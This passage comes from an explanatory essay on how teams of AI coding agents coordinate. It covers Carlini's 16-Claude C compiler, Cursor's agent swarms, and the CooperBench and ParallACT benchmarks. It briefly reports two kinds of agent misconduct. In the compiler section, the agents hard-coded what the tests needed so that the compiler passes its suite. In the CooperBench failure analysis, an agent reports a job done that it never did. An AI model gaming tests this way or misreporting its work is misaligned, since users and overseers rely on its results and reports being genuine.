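Cataldo and Herbsleb applied the measure to two companies. One had 114 developers building a data storage system at three sites in North America. The other had 380 developers building software for cars at eight sites in Europe and India. They counted two people as coordinating if they belonged to the same team and, separately, if they worked at the same location. For the storage company, they also had the comments on each task and the logs of an internal chat system.

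A file counted as faulty if developers had changed it to fix a defect found in the field or, for the car software, in final testing. At the storage company, the estimated probability that a file was faulty was 18.6% lower at the highest observed level of congruence within teams than at the lowest. At the car company it was 7.6% lower, even though congruence there ranged much more widely. Location was more weakly linked to faults, and the link was significant only at the car company.

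Tasks with higher congruence also took less time at both companies. Each kind of congruence had a small effect on its own, but together they were the second most important factor in faster work at the storage company and the third at the car company, behind the developers' experience.

The required links kept changing. A typical developer at the storage company needed to coordinate with about 27 people in a given month, and about three of those links were new. At the car company the figures were about 26 and five. Congruence within teams fell over the life of both projects because new dependencies increasingly crossed the boundaries managers had drawn at the start. The most active developers at the storage company made up for this by using chat and task comments to reach the right people, but most of the others did not.

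These findings are also correlations, and the researchers had no record of phone calls or e-mail. A larger study, *In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence* (Mauerer, Joblin and colleagues, 2021), contradicts the link with defects. It used mailing lists and issue trackers from 25 open-source projects to measure congruence, meaning whether developers who worked on the same file or related files communicated. It found no relation between congruence and bugs or churn, either in the same period or later.

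The two studies defined congruence differently and examined different kinds of organization, so both could be right. Colfer and Baldwin's review found that open-source developers often coordinate by reading and changing the code itself, which a measure based on messages misses. The evidence for a link between congruence and defects comes mainly from companies, so it may not extend to groups that coordinate through shared files, as agents often do.

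### Which measures carry over to copies

None of these studies involved AI agents, so what follows is inference from how the measures work. Three of the problems that the measures reflect have clear counterparts in a team of copies of one model.

In a multi-agent system, the counterpart to the number of contributors is the number of agents that edited a part. Each agent has read different files and can misunderstand what another did. The effect may be weaker than among people, since another copy brings in fewer new habits and conventions than another engineer would.

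Lost knowledge could be a bigger problem for agents than for people. A.dll had no former engineers, and an engineer who has moved to another project can usually still answer questions. When an agent's context ends, the next copy has only the code and whatever notes the agent left. When sixteen copies of Claude built a C compiler, each session started with a fresh context. In a project like that, nearly all earlier contributors are in effect former engineers. But their replacements have identical training and can read the code quickly.

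Ownership can also be unclear among agents, and an agent's role is a poor guide to it. Owners are valuable partly because they remember why the code is the way it is. If five copies take turns as the "billing agent", each with a new context, they nominally own the module, but none of them remembers its history. The share of edits made within one continuous context would probably measure ownership better than the share made under one role.

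The measure of coordination requirements can be applied to multi-agent systems almost unchanged, because logs record which agent edited which file. Measuring the coordination that took place is harder, since a count of messages would miss cases where one agent reads another's notes.

The measures based on levels and departments have no obvious counterpart in a team of agents. The team may have a lead, but Destefanis and Aste found that the title has little effect on who talks to whom. Distance between offices, time zones and national cultures don't apply either. Copies of one model also don't differ as experts and novices do, except that one copy may have read the relevant code and another may not have.

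## Sixteen copies of Claude building a C compiler

A team of agents can also have no organization chart. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026 by Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor.

The copies worked for two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions, and wrote 100,000 lines of Rust code at a cost of just under $20,000. Their compiler could build version 6.9 of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processors. For x86 processors, it still needed GCC, a long-established compiler, to produce the code that runs first at startup. The copies' compiler passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Carlini set the goals and a few design features and kept improving the tests, but wrote none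 of the compiler.

### Dividing the work without a coordinator

Each agent ran in an endless loop of sessions, each starting with an empty context and a prompt to break the problem into small pieces, choose what to do next and keep going. The agents shared their files through Git, a tool that records and merges different contributors' changes to code. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file, such as "parse_if_statement.txt", to a shared folder as a lock. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git accepted only the first lock, and the second agent had to choose another task. After finishing, an agent merged the others' latest changes into its own copy, uploaded the result and deleted the lock.

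No agent was in charge, and the agents couldn't message each other. They could only leave notes in the shared files, a form of the stigmergy that Colfer and Baldwin describe. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), an analysis by an experienced compiler writer, found that these notes included a guide in each of the 32 source directories, averaging 560 lines. Carlini gave a few agents special jobs, such as merging duplicate code or maintaining the documentation.

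A lock protects only a file name, so two agents that describe the same bug in different words can both claim it. Copies of one model may be less prone to this because they often choose the same names. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that, of 30 agents that started at the same time on one model, 18 created a Git branch (a separate line of work) named "mvp-game-loop". Matching names cause clashes when agents want separate branches, but they would make locks more reliable, because the second agent would find the name taken.

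Locks worked badly at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin reports that 20 agents slowed to the pace of two or three when they claimed tasks through one shared file, because they held locks too long or failed to release them. The agents also avoided difficult tasks. Using a separate file for each task may have reduced waiting among the compiler agents, but Cursor also used different models, so the reason for the difference is uncertain.

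### The bug that every agent met

While hundreds of tests were failing, the agents could easily divide the work by each picking a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to make it build a different open-source program, such as SQLite or Lua. Then they moved on to the Linux kernel, which is a single huge job. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes, so having 16 agents no longer helped. The locks probably helped little, because an agent that claimed a different task still couldn't get past the bug.

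Carlini solved this with GCC, which already builds Linux correctly. The kernel consists of thousands of source files, and a compiler translates them one at a time before another program joins the results. Compilers for the same processor follow written conventions for how functions pass data to each other, so some files can come from one compiler and some from another. A new test program took advantage of this:

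1. It chose a random subset of the kernel's files for the new compiler and compiled the rest, which was most of the kernel, with GCC.
2. It checked whether the combined kernel worked. If so, the problem was not in the subset.
3. If the kernel failed, the program recompiled some of the subset with GCC and tried again, to narrow down which files were responsible.

An invented example shows why the agents then found different bugs. Suppose the kernel has 1,000 files and the new compiler gets ten of them wrong, each because of a different bug. If the new compiler compiles every file, the kernel always fails, and every agent starts with whichever bug appears first. If it compiles only 50 random files, the kernel fails about 40% of the time, and nearly four in five of those failures come from a single bad file. Two agents with single-file failures have a one in ten chance of facing the same bad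 file, and each can find its bad file by halving the list of 50 files about six times.

This works only for bugs that affect few files. A bug that broke half the files would turn up in almost any subset, so all the agents would still run into it.

Mixing in GCC's files can also expose a mistake that the new compiler makes consistently. If it always passed two values between functions in the wrong order, its files would still work together, just as the two halves of the payment program do if both use dollars. But they would fail when combined with GCC's files, which follow the written convention.

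### Pairs of files that failed only together

Even after the compiler could handle each file in these tests, some pairs of files still broke the kernel:

| First file compiled by | Second file compiled by | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| GCC | GCC | works |
| New compiler | GCC | works |
| GCC | New compiler | works |
| New compiler | New compiler | fails |

Carlini gives no example, but inconsistent handling of 32-bit numbers could produce this pattern. Processors often keep a 32-bit number in a 64-bit register. The new compiler's code might leave stray bits in the unused half when it passes a number to another file, but assume that half is zero when it receives one. If GCC's code clears the unused half when passing a number and ignores it when receiving one, each file works when GCC compiles the other, and the program fails only when the new compiler compiles both.

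Small random subsets rarely contain both files of such a pair. In the invented kernel, a subset of 50 files does so about once in 400 tries. The project therefore needed *delta debugging*, a method that starts with a large set of files that fails and tries removing groups of them. A group stays out if the kernel still fails without it, and goes back in if the kernel works, because the failure depends on something in that group. Repeating this with smaller and smaller groups leaves only the files needed to cause the failure, in this case two.

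These failures resemble interface failures, but they don't show that two agents' work was incompatible. The two files are parts of Linux written by people, and the same compiler translated both. The cause could be one agent's mistake or a mismatch between parts of the compiler that different agents wrote.

### The same task or the same mistake?

The agents could see and fix the bug they hit while building the kernel, so it wasn't a blind spot. They all hit it because it was in the program they shared, and a different model or a human trying to build the kernel would have run into it too. The agents did tend to choose the same work, since each usually took the next most obvious problem. Carlini had no comparison team of mixed models, so the experiment can't show whether different models would have spread out across more problems, and they might not have, since the same bug would have blocked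 them too.

Agents running on OpenAI's models converged on the same problems in much the same way when Cursor used them to build a web browser. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that when every change had to be completely correct, one small error could halt the whole system. Many agents then tried to fix the same issue and interfered with each other's work. Cursor responded by tolerating a small, steady number of errors and letting the agents continue with their own tasks.

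Open-ended tasks give better evidence that copies make similar choices. When Anthropic asked a group of agents running the same model to each create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects also ran into similar failures, even though they could communicate. These failures are closer to evidence of correlated errors, but Anthropic doesn't report how many there were or compare the agents with a group running different models.

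The compiler's duplicated functions are weaker evidence. Carlini assigned an agent to merge them because language models often rewrite functions that already exist. The simplest explanation is that an agent doesn't know what is in a file it hasn't read, and a single agent working over many sessions would have the same problem. The duplicates could reveal a blind spot if several contained the same mistake, but no one appears to have compared them.

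Late in the project, new features also began to break old ones. Carlini added stricter automatic tests for every change, but new features and fixes kept breaking existing code as the project neared the limits of the model's ability. Some of these breakages may have been interface failures, in which an agent changed a function without knowing what other code expected of it. But an agent can also do this to its own earlier work, especially if every session starts with an empty context. Carlini did not sort the breakages by cause, so we can't tell how many came from dividing the work among 16 agents.

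### A textbook design

Lattner (2026), who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler*. The project's first major change set up the basic architecture all at once. That architecture followed the classic structure of a compiler and closely resembled LLVM, even in the names of some instructions. So the boundaries between the parts came from an early plan and from designs that every copy had learned in training, not from negotiation among the 16 agents.

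This makes a C compiler a favorable case for copies. Textbooks and decades of public code describe what each stage of a compiler should pass to the next, so agents that never exchange a message can still expect the same inputs and outputs. A company's billing software has no such standard design, so agents writing it would have to guess more.

Lattner found the compiler's mistakes more revealing than its successes, because several design choices seemed meant for passing tests rather than for general use. According to gu-log's *Swift Creator Chris Lattner Reviews Claude's C Compiler* (2026), a summary of the review, the compiler did not read the system's real header files, which declare standard functions, because the agents had hard-coded what the tests needed. Lattner concluded that the compiler would not work well far beyond its test suite. All 16 agents had to satisfy the same tests, which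 could explain such shortcuts without any shared blind spot.

Tests could also explain why the compiler accepts many programs that the C standard requires it to flag, such as ones that do arithmetic on whole data structures. Existing programs such as SQLite are valid, so a compiler can build them without checking for these errors. Shape of Code instead attributes the missing checks to the training data, in which most code is valid. A free collection of tests covers the standard's 80 rules of this kind, and giving it to a new team of copies would help separate the explanations. If the team then added the checks, only the tests had been missing.

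### A repeated mistake with signed numbers

Later bug reports contain a pattern that looks more like a blind spot. According to a public bug report, Claude's compiler silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen, two tools that generate random C programs to test compilers. Regehr (2026), who leads the research group that made both tools, continued testing with YARPGen and had OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, fix each bug the tests exposed. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 further programs from each tool exposed no more bugs.

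Judging by Codex's descriptions, ten of the 11 bugs involved the sign or width of whole numbers. In C, 32 bits that are all ones mean −1 if the variable is signed and 4,294,967,295 if it is unsigned. To widen this number to 64 bits, a compiler must fill the added bits with ones if it is signed and zeros if it is unsigned. Four of the ten bugs were in optimizations that shrink 64-bit operations to 32 bits, and two were in the step that translates C into the compiler's internal form. The other four affected constants, division, branches and the instructions for x86 processors.

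Copies with a shared blind spot would produce this pattern if different agents wrote those parts. No one seems to have checked which agents wrote them, although the project's public page, Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, includes a history of 3,982 saved changes that might show this. Another possible explanation is that YARPGen's programs, which consist largely of integer arithmetic, tend to expose this kind of bug. Most of the bugs also looked to Regehr like mistakes that anyone might make after reading the C standard carelessly.

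Both translation bugs came from code that called a function named "get_expr_type", apparently to learn an expression's type in C. The function could instead return a wider type that the compiler used for storage. Copies of one model may be especially likely to repeat a wrong guess about what a function returns, but this function's name could have misled people too.

Regehr gave Codex a short program that triggered each bug, along with GCC and LLVM for comparison, but did not try the same with Claude. Codex's success therefore isn't evidence that a different model is better at fixing Claude's mistakes.

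### Other large projects

In September 2026, dozens of Claude agents completed a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Their early attempts failed because they lost track of the project's state and, according to DAPLab (2026), duplicated work. They succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded how the statements depended on each other and showed which ones were ready to prove.

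*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 copies of a newer model repeated the proof without that platform. One agent led the other 999. They had a list of 60 statements to prove, 47 lemmas from the earlier proof and a shared database for claiming tasks, and they finished in 28.7 hours. The list gave agents different places to start, as the random subsets of the kernel did. An agent can also use a result stated in Lean without knowing how another agent proved it, and Lean rejects any use that doesn't fit the statement.

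A later project at Cursor shows more directly that copies of one model can collide often or rarely, depending on how the work is organized. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) compares an old and a new system for coordinating agents as they rebuilt SQLite from its documentation. With Grok 4.5 in every role, the old system produced three separate SQL packages and more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor paused it, less than two hours in. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours.

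Cursor tested the new system with two single-model teams and two mixed teams, in which one model planned and a cheaper one wrote the code. After four hours, the four teams passed between 73% and 85% of a hidden test suite, and all later reached 100%. The mixed teams were mainly a way to reduce costs. Within each team, all the coding agents ran on the same model, so the comparison can't show whether using different models to write the code would have avoided shared mistakes.

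## Two agents changing one repository at the same time

In a project as large as the C compiler, it is hard to tell which faults come from dividing the work. Two benchmarks from 2026 use only two agents, which change the same *repository*, a project's folder of code and its saved history. The researchers also gave both tasks to a single agent using the same model. If that agent succeeds where the pair fails, the model has the necessary skills, and the failure must come from dividing the work.

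### Pairs of features in CooperBench

Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built the 652 tasks in *CooperBench* from 12 open-source libraries. They picked 34 points in the libraries' histories and wrote a pool of new features for each. Every pair of features from a pool is a task, so a pool of six gives 15 tasks. Each pool has one reference solution that passes the tests for all its features, so the features are compatible. But the researchers chose features that touch the same code, and in 77% of the tasks the separate reference solutions for the two features conflict.

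Each agent reads only its own feature's description and works in its own copy of the repository. The agents can message each other and are told that their work will end up in one program. Git then merges the two sets of edits, and a small model resolves trivial conflicts such as differences in indentation. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes both features' tests. The features are modest, averaging 52 changed lines.

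| Model | One agent builds both features | Two agents build one each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

These percentages come from the paper's counts of solved tasks. Khatua and colleagues summarize the result for the two best models as 25% of tasks solved, about half of what one agent achieves.

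Two developers can probably build these features separately. In a later version of the study, which Khatua and colleagues presented at a conference in October 2026, pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten. Even when each agent could build its own feature alone, pairs running on the best models failed about half the time.

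On 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. If each added agent also meant another feature to implement, some of this decline would occur even if coordination got no worse.

### What went wrong between the agents

The agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages, with almost no effect on the final result. GPT-5 pairs solved 28% of the tasks with or without messaging. Messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines, so more of their work passed after a plain Git merge (20% of tasks, up from 14%). But the later clean-up steps fixed nearly twice as many failures for pairs without messaging, which cancelled this advantage.

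Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing *spatial* coordination (agreeing where to edit) from *semantic* coordination (agreeing on what the code should do). In one task, two agents each had to add an option to the same function of Jinja, a tool for generating web pages. Their ten messages, totaling over 3,000 words, were mostly about line numbers. The first agent's option controlled whether the function treats "CA" and "ca" as different, and by default it was supposed to treat them as the same. The second agent also added this option to avoid a merge conflict, but reported the opposite default, and neither agent noticed the discrepancy.

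The researchers read 50 failed runs by hand and sorted them by underlying cause:

- **Expectation (42%).** One agent explained what it was doing, but the other worked as if it weren't. For example, an agent announced that it would call a function its partner was writing, and the partner said where it would put the code. The first agent then carried on as though that code would not exist, and the merge failed.
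- **Commitment (32%).** An agent didn't do what it had promised. One agent said it would add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported the job done, but the check was missing from the merged program. Its partner couldn't have noticed, because it had no access to the other copy of the repository.
- **Communication (26%).** The agents failed to exchange information they needed. One asked, "Which approach would you prefer?" and never got an answer, so both went ahead on their own assumptions.

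These shares are rough because they come from only 50 runs. Telling the causes apart also takes judgment, since an agent that doesn't follow a plan may have misunderstood it or not taken it into account.

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), the researchers think that better prompts won't solve the problem and that models need training in collaboration. Their later results suggest that better organization can also help. For a May 2026 update to the project's website, CooperBench (2026), they repeated the tasks with GPT-5.5 and let the agents exchange code through Git. One agent passed 56% of the tasks, and two agents passed 51%. The gap was much smaller than GPT-5's, but the tools had changed along with the model, so the newer model may not be the only reason.

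The update also tested a team with a lead, a shared task list and shared notes, which passed 61% of its tasks. The lead built one feature, then added its partner's work and reran the tests. In a smaller trial of about 50 tasks, the pass rate fell from 62% to 33% without the shared notes and to 42% without the task list. The organized team was still slower than one agent, with a median time of 4 minutes 23 seconds per task compared with 3 minutes 50 seconds, because the lead spent about two minutes on integration after its partner had finished.

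### A stricter test

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that belong to two developers who may not know about each other. Its benchmark, ParallACT, has 155 pairs of requirements from 11 open-source projects. One requirement in each pair comes from an existing benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and the other is a separate request that a different developer might plausibly make. The researchers wrote 27 of the pairs and gave them as examples to GPT 5.6 Sol, which generated the other 128.

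In the 70 *complementary* pairs, one agent's code has to work with the other's through a shared interface. In the 85 *contradictory* pairs, both agents have to change the same code, and their obvious solutions conflict. The term "contradictory" is a little misleading, since one program can always satisfy both requirements.

A contradictory pair from Ansible, a tool for managing computers, concerns a function that checks whether text is a valid variable name. One requirement is to reject accented letters and reserved words such as "True" in every version of Python. The other is to add an option for accepting names joined by dots, such as "foo.bar". A short joint solution is to split the text at the dots and apply the stricter rules to each piece. But one reference solution replaces the body of the function while the other builds on the old body, so a merge tool can't combine them.

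Mediratta and colleagues ran tests to make sure that every pair really needed coordination. A contradictory pair had to meet five conditions:

1. The original program fails both requirements' tests.
2. Each reference solution passes its own tests when applied alone.
3. Applying both sets of edits one after the other fails the combined tests.
4. Merging them with Git also fails.
5. A specially written joint solution passes.

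For a complementary pair, the two reference solutions had to pass the shared integration test together, and each had to fail it alone. The researchers also rejected pairs that looked like two halves of one task and checked every remaining pair by hand. These conditions apply to the reference solutions, so agents can still pass by chance if they write different code that happens to be compatible.

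When agents worked in parallel, Mediratta and colleagues tried three ways of combining their edits and counted a success if any worked. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.8 on 35 complementary and 50 contradictory pairs. Cost is a weighted token count, relative to one agent given both requirements.

| Arrangement | Complementary: passed | Cost | Contradictory: passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
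| One agent with both requirements | 86% | 1.00 | 62% | 1.00 |
| One agent directing two subagents | 77% | 1.18 | 58% | 1.58 |
| Two agents, one turn each | 77% | 1.12 | 54% | 1.18 |
| Two agents, two turns each | 80% | 1.49 | 50% | 1.88 |
| In parallel, unaware of each other | 57% | 1.14 | 16% | 1.17 |
| In parallel, aware of each other | 60% | 1.21 | 26% | 1.14 |
| In parallel, free messaging | 63% | 1.43 | 20% | 1.42 |
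| In parallel, messages at set points | 71% | 1.43 | 22% | 1.63 |
| In parallel, messages plus the partner's requirement | 83% | 1.31 | 56% | 2.74 |

Splitting the work between two unaware agents reduced the number of contradictory pairs solved from 31 to 8, and the number of complementary pairs solved from 30 to 20. The drop on contradictory pairs also appeared in the 12 pairs written by people rather than a model, where one agent solved eight and the unaware agents solved none.

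The researchers also ran one open-weight model from each of the Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM families, using two coding tools. On all 155 pairs, the models' average success fell from 72% to 53% for complementary pairs and from 60% to 19% for contradictory ones. So the problem isn't specific to Claude. But the benchmark contains only pairs chosen to need coordination, so the size of the drop doesn't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary projects.

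### Taking turns, knowing about a partner and sending messages

Letting the second agent start from the first one's finished code recovered most of the loss on contradictory pairs, at almost the same cost as parallel work. The second agent could read the code, so it needed no message. However, it had to wait for the first agent to finish, which may be acceptable for two agents but not for a hundred.

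Even then, in 23% of handoffs on contradictory pairs, the second agent removed at least half the lines the first agent had just added. When this happened, the first requirement passed in 37% of runs, compared with 73% otherwise. Showing agents the history of earlier edits raised the share of handoffs with such overwriting from 15% to 30%. Judging from the transcripts, agents often seem to have mistaken their predecessor's edits for a failed attempt at their own task. This may be partly because they were told in the prompt that another agent had already worked in the repository, but not that this agent had a different requirement.

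Telling parallel agents about each other did not significantly improve Claude's performance. This is less surprising given that the prompt mentioned "a related requirement" without describing it or explaining that both sets of changes would have to work together.

Messaging helped somewhat more. In the best version, agents had separate inboxes and instructions to check them at set points. They passed 77% of complementary pairs and 32% of contradictory pairs. On the contradictory pairs, this version cost 2.23 times as much as using one agent. The open-weight models also made small gains with messaging.

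The agents usually discussed the right part of the code, but often too late. They left about a third of the messages unread, and read only 21–23% before they started editing. Agents in ParallACT must run a command to check for messages, so delivering them automatically might help. But this can't fully solve the problem, because CooperBench delivered messages automatically and they still didn't improve success.

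Agreements didn't solve the problem either. The agents reached a concrete agreement in 59% of conversations about contradictory pairs. But 61% of the runs with an agreement still ended in a merge conflict, and only 19% of those passed. Some agents agreed on a design and then both edited the same function. Unlike many of the agents in CooperBench, they often tried to keep their promises but failed.

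The most successful parallel agents received each other's requirements. They passed nearly as many pairs as a single agent, but cost 2.74 times as much on contradictory pairs. In 85% of the conversations about contradictory pairs, the agents decided who would own the disputed code. Runs with an owner passed 61% of the time, compared with 29% without one, though agents may also find it easier to choose an owner on easier tasks. Besides sharing the requirements, this arrangement included a prompt explaining that both requirements had to hold after the merge, and a command that let agents wait up to 90 seconds for a reply.

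The arrangement with subagents is probably the most relevant to a user who splits one job among several agents. A lead agent read both requirements and assigned each to a separate subagent, but was not allowed to write code itself. With Claude, this did about as well as one agent writing everything. The open-weight models did significantly worse than with one agent, passing 59% of complementary and 46% of contradictory pairs. The lead could run its subagents in sequence, so this arrangement doesn't always test parallel work.

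### A list where the caller expects a dictionary

Mediratta and colleagues illustrate an interface failure with a lookup function that returns a list to code that expects a dictionary. Suppose this happens in the web shop. One copy writes a function that finds the prices of the products in an order, and another writes the invoice code. Neither requirement specifies the format of the prices.

The first copy's function returns a *list*, a series of values in order, such as 10.99 and 5.00. The second copy's code expects a *dictionary*, which stores each value under a label, and looks up the price of "mug". Both forms are reasonable. The first copy's test checks for a list and passes. The second copy can't run a function that doesn't exist yet, so its test uses a stand-in that returns a dictionary, and this test passes too. The code is in different files, so Git merges it without reporting a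 conflict. On the first real order, Python stops with an error because items in a list are looked up by position, not by label.

The reverse mismatch can be harder to notice. Suppose the first copy's code returns a dictionary that stores the price $10.99 under product number 1047, and the second copy's code adds up the result as if it were a list of prices. Python sums the product numbers instead of the prices, so the customer is billed $1,047 and no error message appears.

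In both cases, either copy could have fixed the problem in a minute if it had known about the other's choice. In ParallACT, 53% of Claude's failures on complementary pairs were of this general kind, in which the edits merged but the two halves didn't match on a name, a function's inputs and outputs, or the form of the data. Other experiments directly test how much of such an interface someone has to write down beforehand.

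A real complementary pair failed in a different way. Vuls, a program that looks for known security flaws, identifies each device by standard names for its hardware and software. One agent had to make Vuls recognize the hardware of a network device called FortiSwitch. The other had to make Vuls choose software names based on the hardware it recognized. The second agent didn't know that the first was adding FortiSwitch hardware, so it wrote its own code to add the hardware name, using a different part of the device's data. Their edits overlapped, and Git reported a conflict. Keeping both versions would have listed the hardware twice. With Claude, the pair succeeded once the agents knew about each other, even without exchanging messages.

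### Separating skill from information

Claude's results on contradictory pairs allow a more direct check of whether the agents lacked skill. Mediratta and colleagues tested each unaware agent's edits separately. The first agent passed its own tests in 68% of cases, the second in 92%, and at least one of them in 98%. The share in which both passed is therefore

68% + 92% − 98% = 62%.

Together, the two agents could do their separate jobs about as often as one agent given both requirements could do the whole job, but only 16% of the pairs produced a working program.

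The difference was even clearer when agents could run the final tests while they worked. One agent with both requirements solved 98% of the contradictory pairs. Two unaware agents, each given the tests for its own requirement, both passed them in 98% of cases, but their combined work passed in only 38%. In almost every failure, both agents had done their assigned jobs correctly.

In 92% of the single agent's failures without access to the tests, its code differed from what the tests required, for example by returning the wrong value or putting logic in the wrong function. Some of these errors could be blind spots, though others may come from vague requirements. Nobody appears to have checked whether the errors recur when the same agent tries again. But both arrangements used the same model, so its blind spots can't easily explain why two agents did so much worse than one.

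Part of the loss occurs because neither benchmark lets the parallel agents inspect and repair the merged program after they finish. In ordinary software development, someone would see the merge conflict or failing test and fix the code. CooperBench's organized team had a lead to do this, and it passed 61% of the tasks even though 79% of its merges produced conflicts. The two benchmarks therefore measure how well agents avoid incompatible work, and probably understate what a team can achieve when one member is responsible for integration.

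Such faults also appeared in earlier multi-agent systems. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that MAST covers more than 1,600 recorded runs from seven frameworks, including AutoGen, ChatDev and CrewAI. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes the three groups as problems in the system's design, such as violated role instructions; misalignment between agents, such as ignoring another agent's input; and missing or incorrect verification.

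*ToMAS* (2026) summarizes MAST as finding that most failures came from specifications and coordination rather than weaknesses in the models. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with a single agent, because a list of a team's failures can't show whether one agent would have avoided them. A language model also labeled the failures across the full set of runs, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), MAST's systems had a shared coordinator and workspace, whereas ParallACT's parallel agents had neither. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) points out that coordination was a central problem in theories of multi-agent systems long before language models.

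### Why similar agents still make incompatible changes

Copies start with the same habits, but in these experiments they read different requirements. In the Ansible task, one copy rewrote the function's body because its requirement called for new rules, while the other kept the old body and added an option. Each made a sensible change for its own request, and either could probably have written the joint solution if it had seen both requests. Claude solved this pair of requests when one agent had all the information.

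Copies can disagree about even a simple default, as they did in the Jinja task. Only the first agent was told that the new option should match an existing sorting function. Shared training didn't give the second agent access to that instruction, so it had to rely on its partner's messages, and it reported the wrong value.

Copies that settle on the same design still don't write identical code. In ParallACT, some pairs failed because the agents used different variable names, quotation marks or import orders on the same lines. A reader might consider the two versions equivalent, but Git compares text. The random sampling that makes a second attempt useful can therefore make merges fail, since a merge may need both agents to write the same line identically.

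Some situations also require the agents to behave differently. If both edit the same function, their changes clash, and if each leaves it to the other, nobody edits it. Mediratta and colleagues saw agents avoid the disputed code entirely, and pairs in which each agent left the merging to its partner. In 32% of CooperBench's Git-sharing pairs with GPT-5.5, both agents submitted identical code. CooperBench attributes this to agents copying each other's changes until both had the same feature and the other feature was gone. Ballestero and colleagues found a similar weakness in their naming experiment, where copies of one model had more trouble than different models in giving different answers. Assigning the disputed code to one agent means that neither has to guess who should act.

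Similarity might still help in some cases. Unaware copies of Claude solved 57% of the complementary pairs, and some of these successes may have come from the copies making the same guess about an interface. To measure this, researchers would have to compare copies of Claude with pairs of different models on the same tasks.

Neither benchmark compares teams of copies with mixed teams. Khatua and colleagues describe how to run mixed pairs but report results only for same-model pairs. Mixed pairs would double the number of tasks, because either model could build either feature. Mediratta and colleagues tested seven combinations of model and coding tool, also using the same model for both agents. Their results show that teams of copies perform much worse when each agent has only part of the information, but not whether a mixed team's performance would drop more or less.

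## How much of an interface must be written down

Mediratta and colleagues tested unaware copies of Claude, some of which may have written compatible code because they guess alike. If so, a user whose agents all run on one model could write down less of an interface. Whether that is safe depends on what an interface has to contain and how often two copies fill a gap the same way.

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compared two ways of dividing a small program that produces an alphabetical index. The conventional way made each processing step a module, so every module depended on how the program stored its text. Parnas's alternative kept the storage format inside one module, and the others got text only by calling its functions. Once the programmers had agreed on those functions, they could build their modules separately, and a later change to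 the storage format would affect only one of them.

Both designs need a written interface, because programmers can build parts separately only if they know what each part may assume about the others. Parnas's design needs a shorter one because, according to *Parnas Modular Structure*, an interface should contain only assumptions that are unlikely to change, and each module should hide the details that may change. In the web shop, the catalog's interface should tell the programmer writing billing that the catalog returns prices in cents, but not whether it stores them in a list or a dictionary.

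### Removing detail from a specification

*The Specification Gap*, an experiment from March 2026, measures how well agents perform as they receive less of this information. Each of its 51 tasks is to write a Python *class*, which is a set of data and the functions, called methods, that work on it. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote half of the methods without communicating, and the researcher joined the halves automatically. For comparison, one copy wrote the whole class. The table shows the average share of tests passed at four levels of detail.

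| What the specification contained | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with examples, special cases and data structures | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| The same without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Short descriptions that don't name the data structures | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Only the methods' names and inputs | 55.8% | 24.6% |

Both arrangements lost about 33 percentage points between the top and bottom rows, so the gap between them stayed around 30 points. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, produced similar results. More detail helped the pair, but dividing the work still hurt performance even with the full descriptions.

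The researcher instructed one agent to store data in lists and the other to store it in dictionaries. In a task about student records, the first agent created a list of students and the second wrote methods that looked students up in a dictionary. The joined class failed all 31 tests, whereas a single agent with the full description passed 30. Without these instructions, two copies might both have chosen a dictionary, so the experiment doesn't show how often copies disagree by themselves.

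The single agent also had the advantage of seeing the class's *constructor* (the method that sets up the data), which the pair could not see. In a follow-up with 50 tasks, the researcher showed all the agents the constructor and told the pair to keep it unchanged. The pair passed 56.6% of the tests and the single agent 72.3%, averaged over the four levels. *The Specification Gap* attributes the remaining difference to the pair working independently, regardless of the steering. But the agents still had their opposing instructions, so the follow-up can't rule out steering as the cause.

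The follow-up allows a rough estimate of how much guessing alike could help. In one condition, a single unsteered agent was given only names and inputs, without the constructor. It had to guess the data structures but had no partner to disagree with, and it passed 44.8% of the tests, compared with 24.9% for the steered pair. Two copies that always made the same guesses should do about as well as this agent, so perfect agreement would add about 20 points. Adding the constructor and the full descriptions raised the single agent's score by another 44 points, to 88.4%. Agreement can't replace that information, because the tests check for particular behavior and two copies can agree on the wrong behavior.

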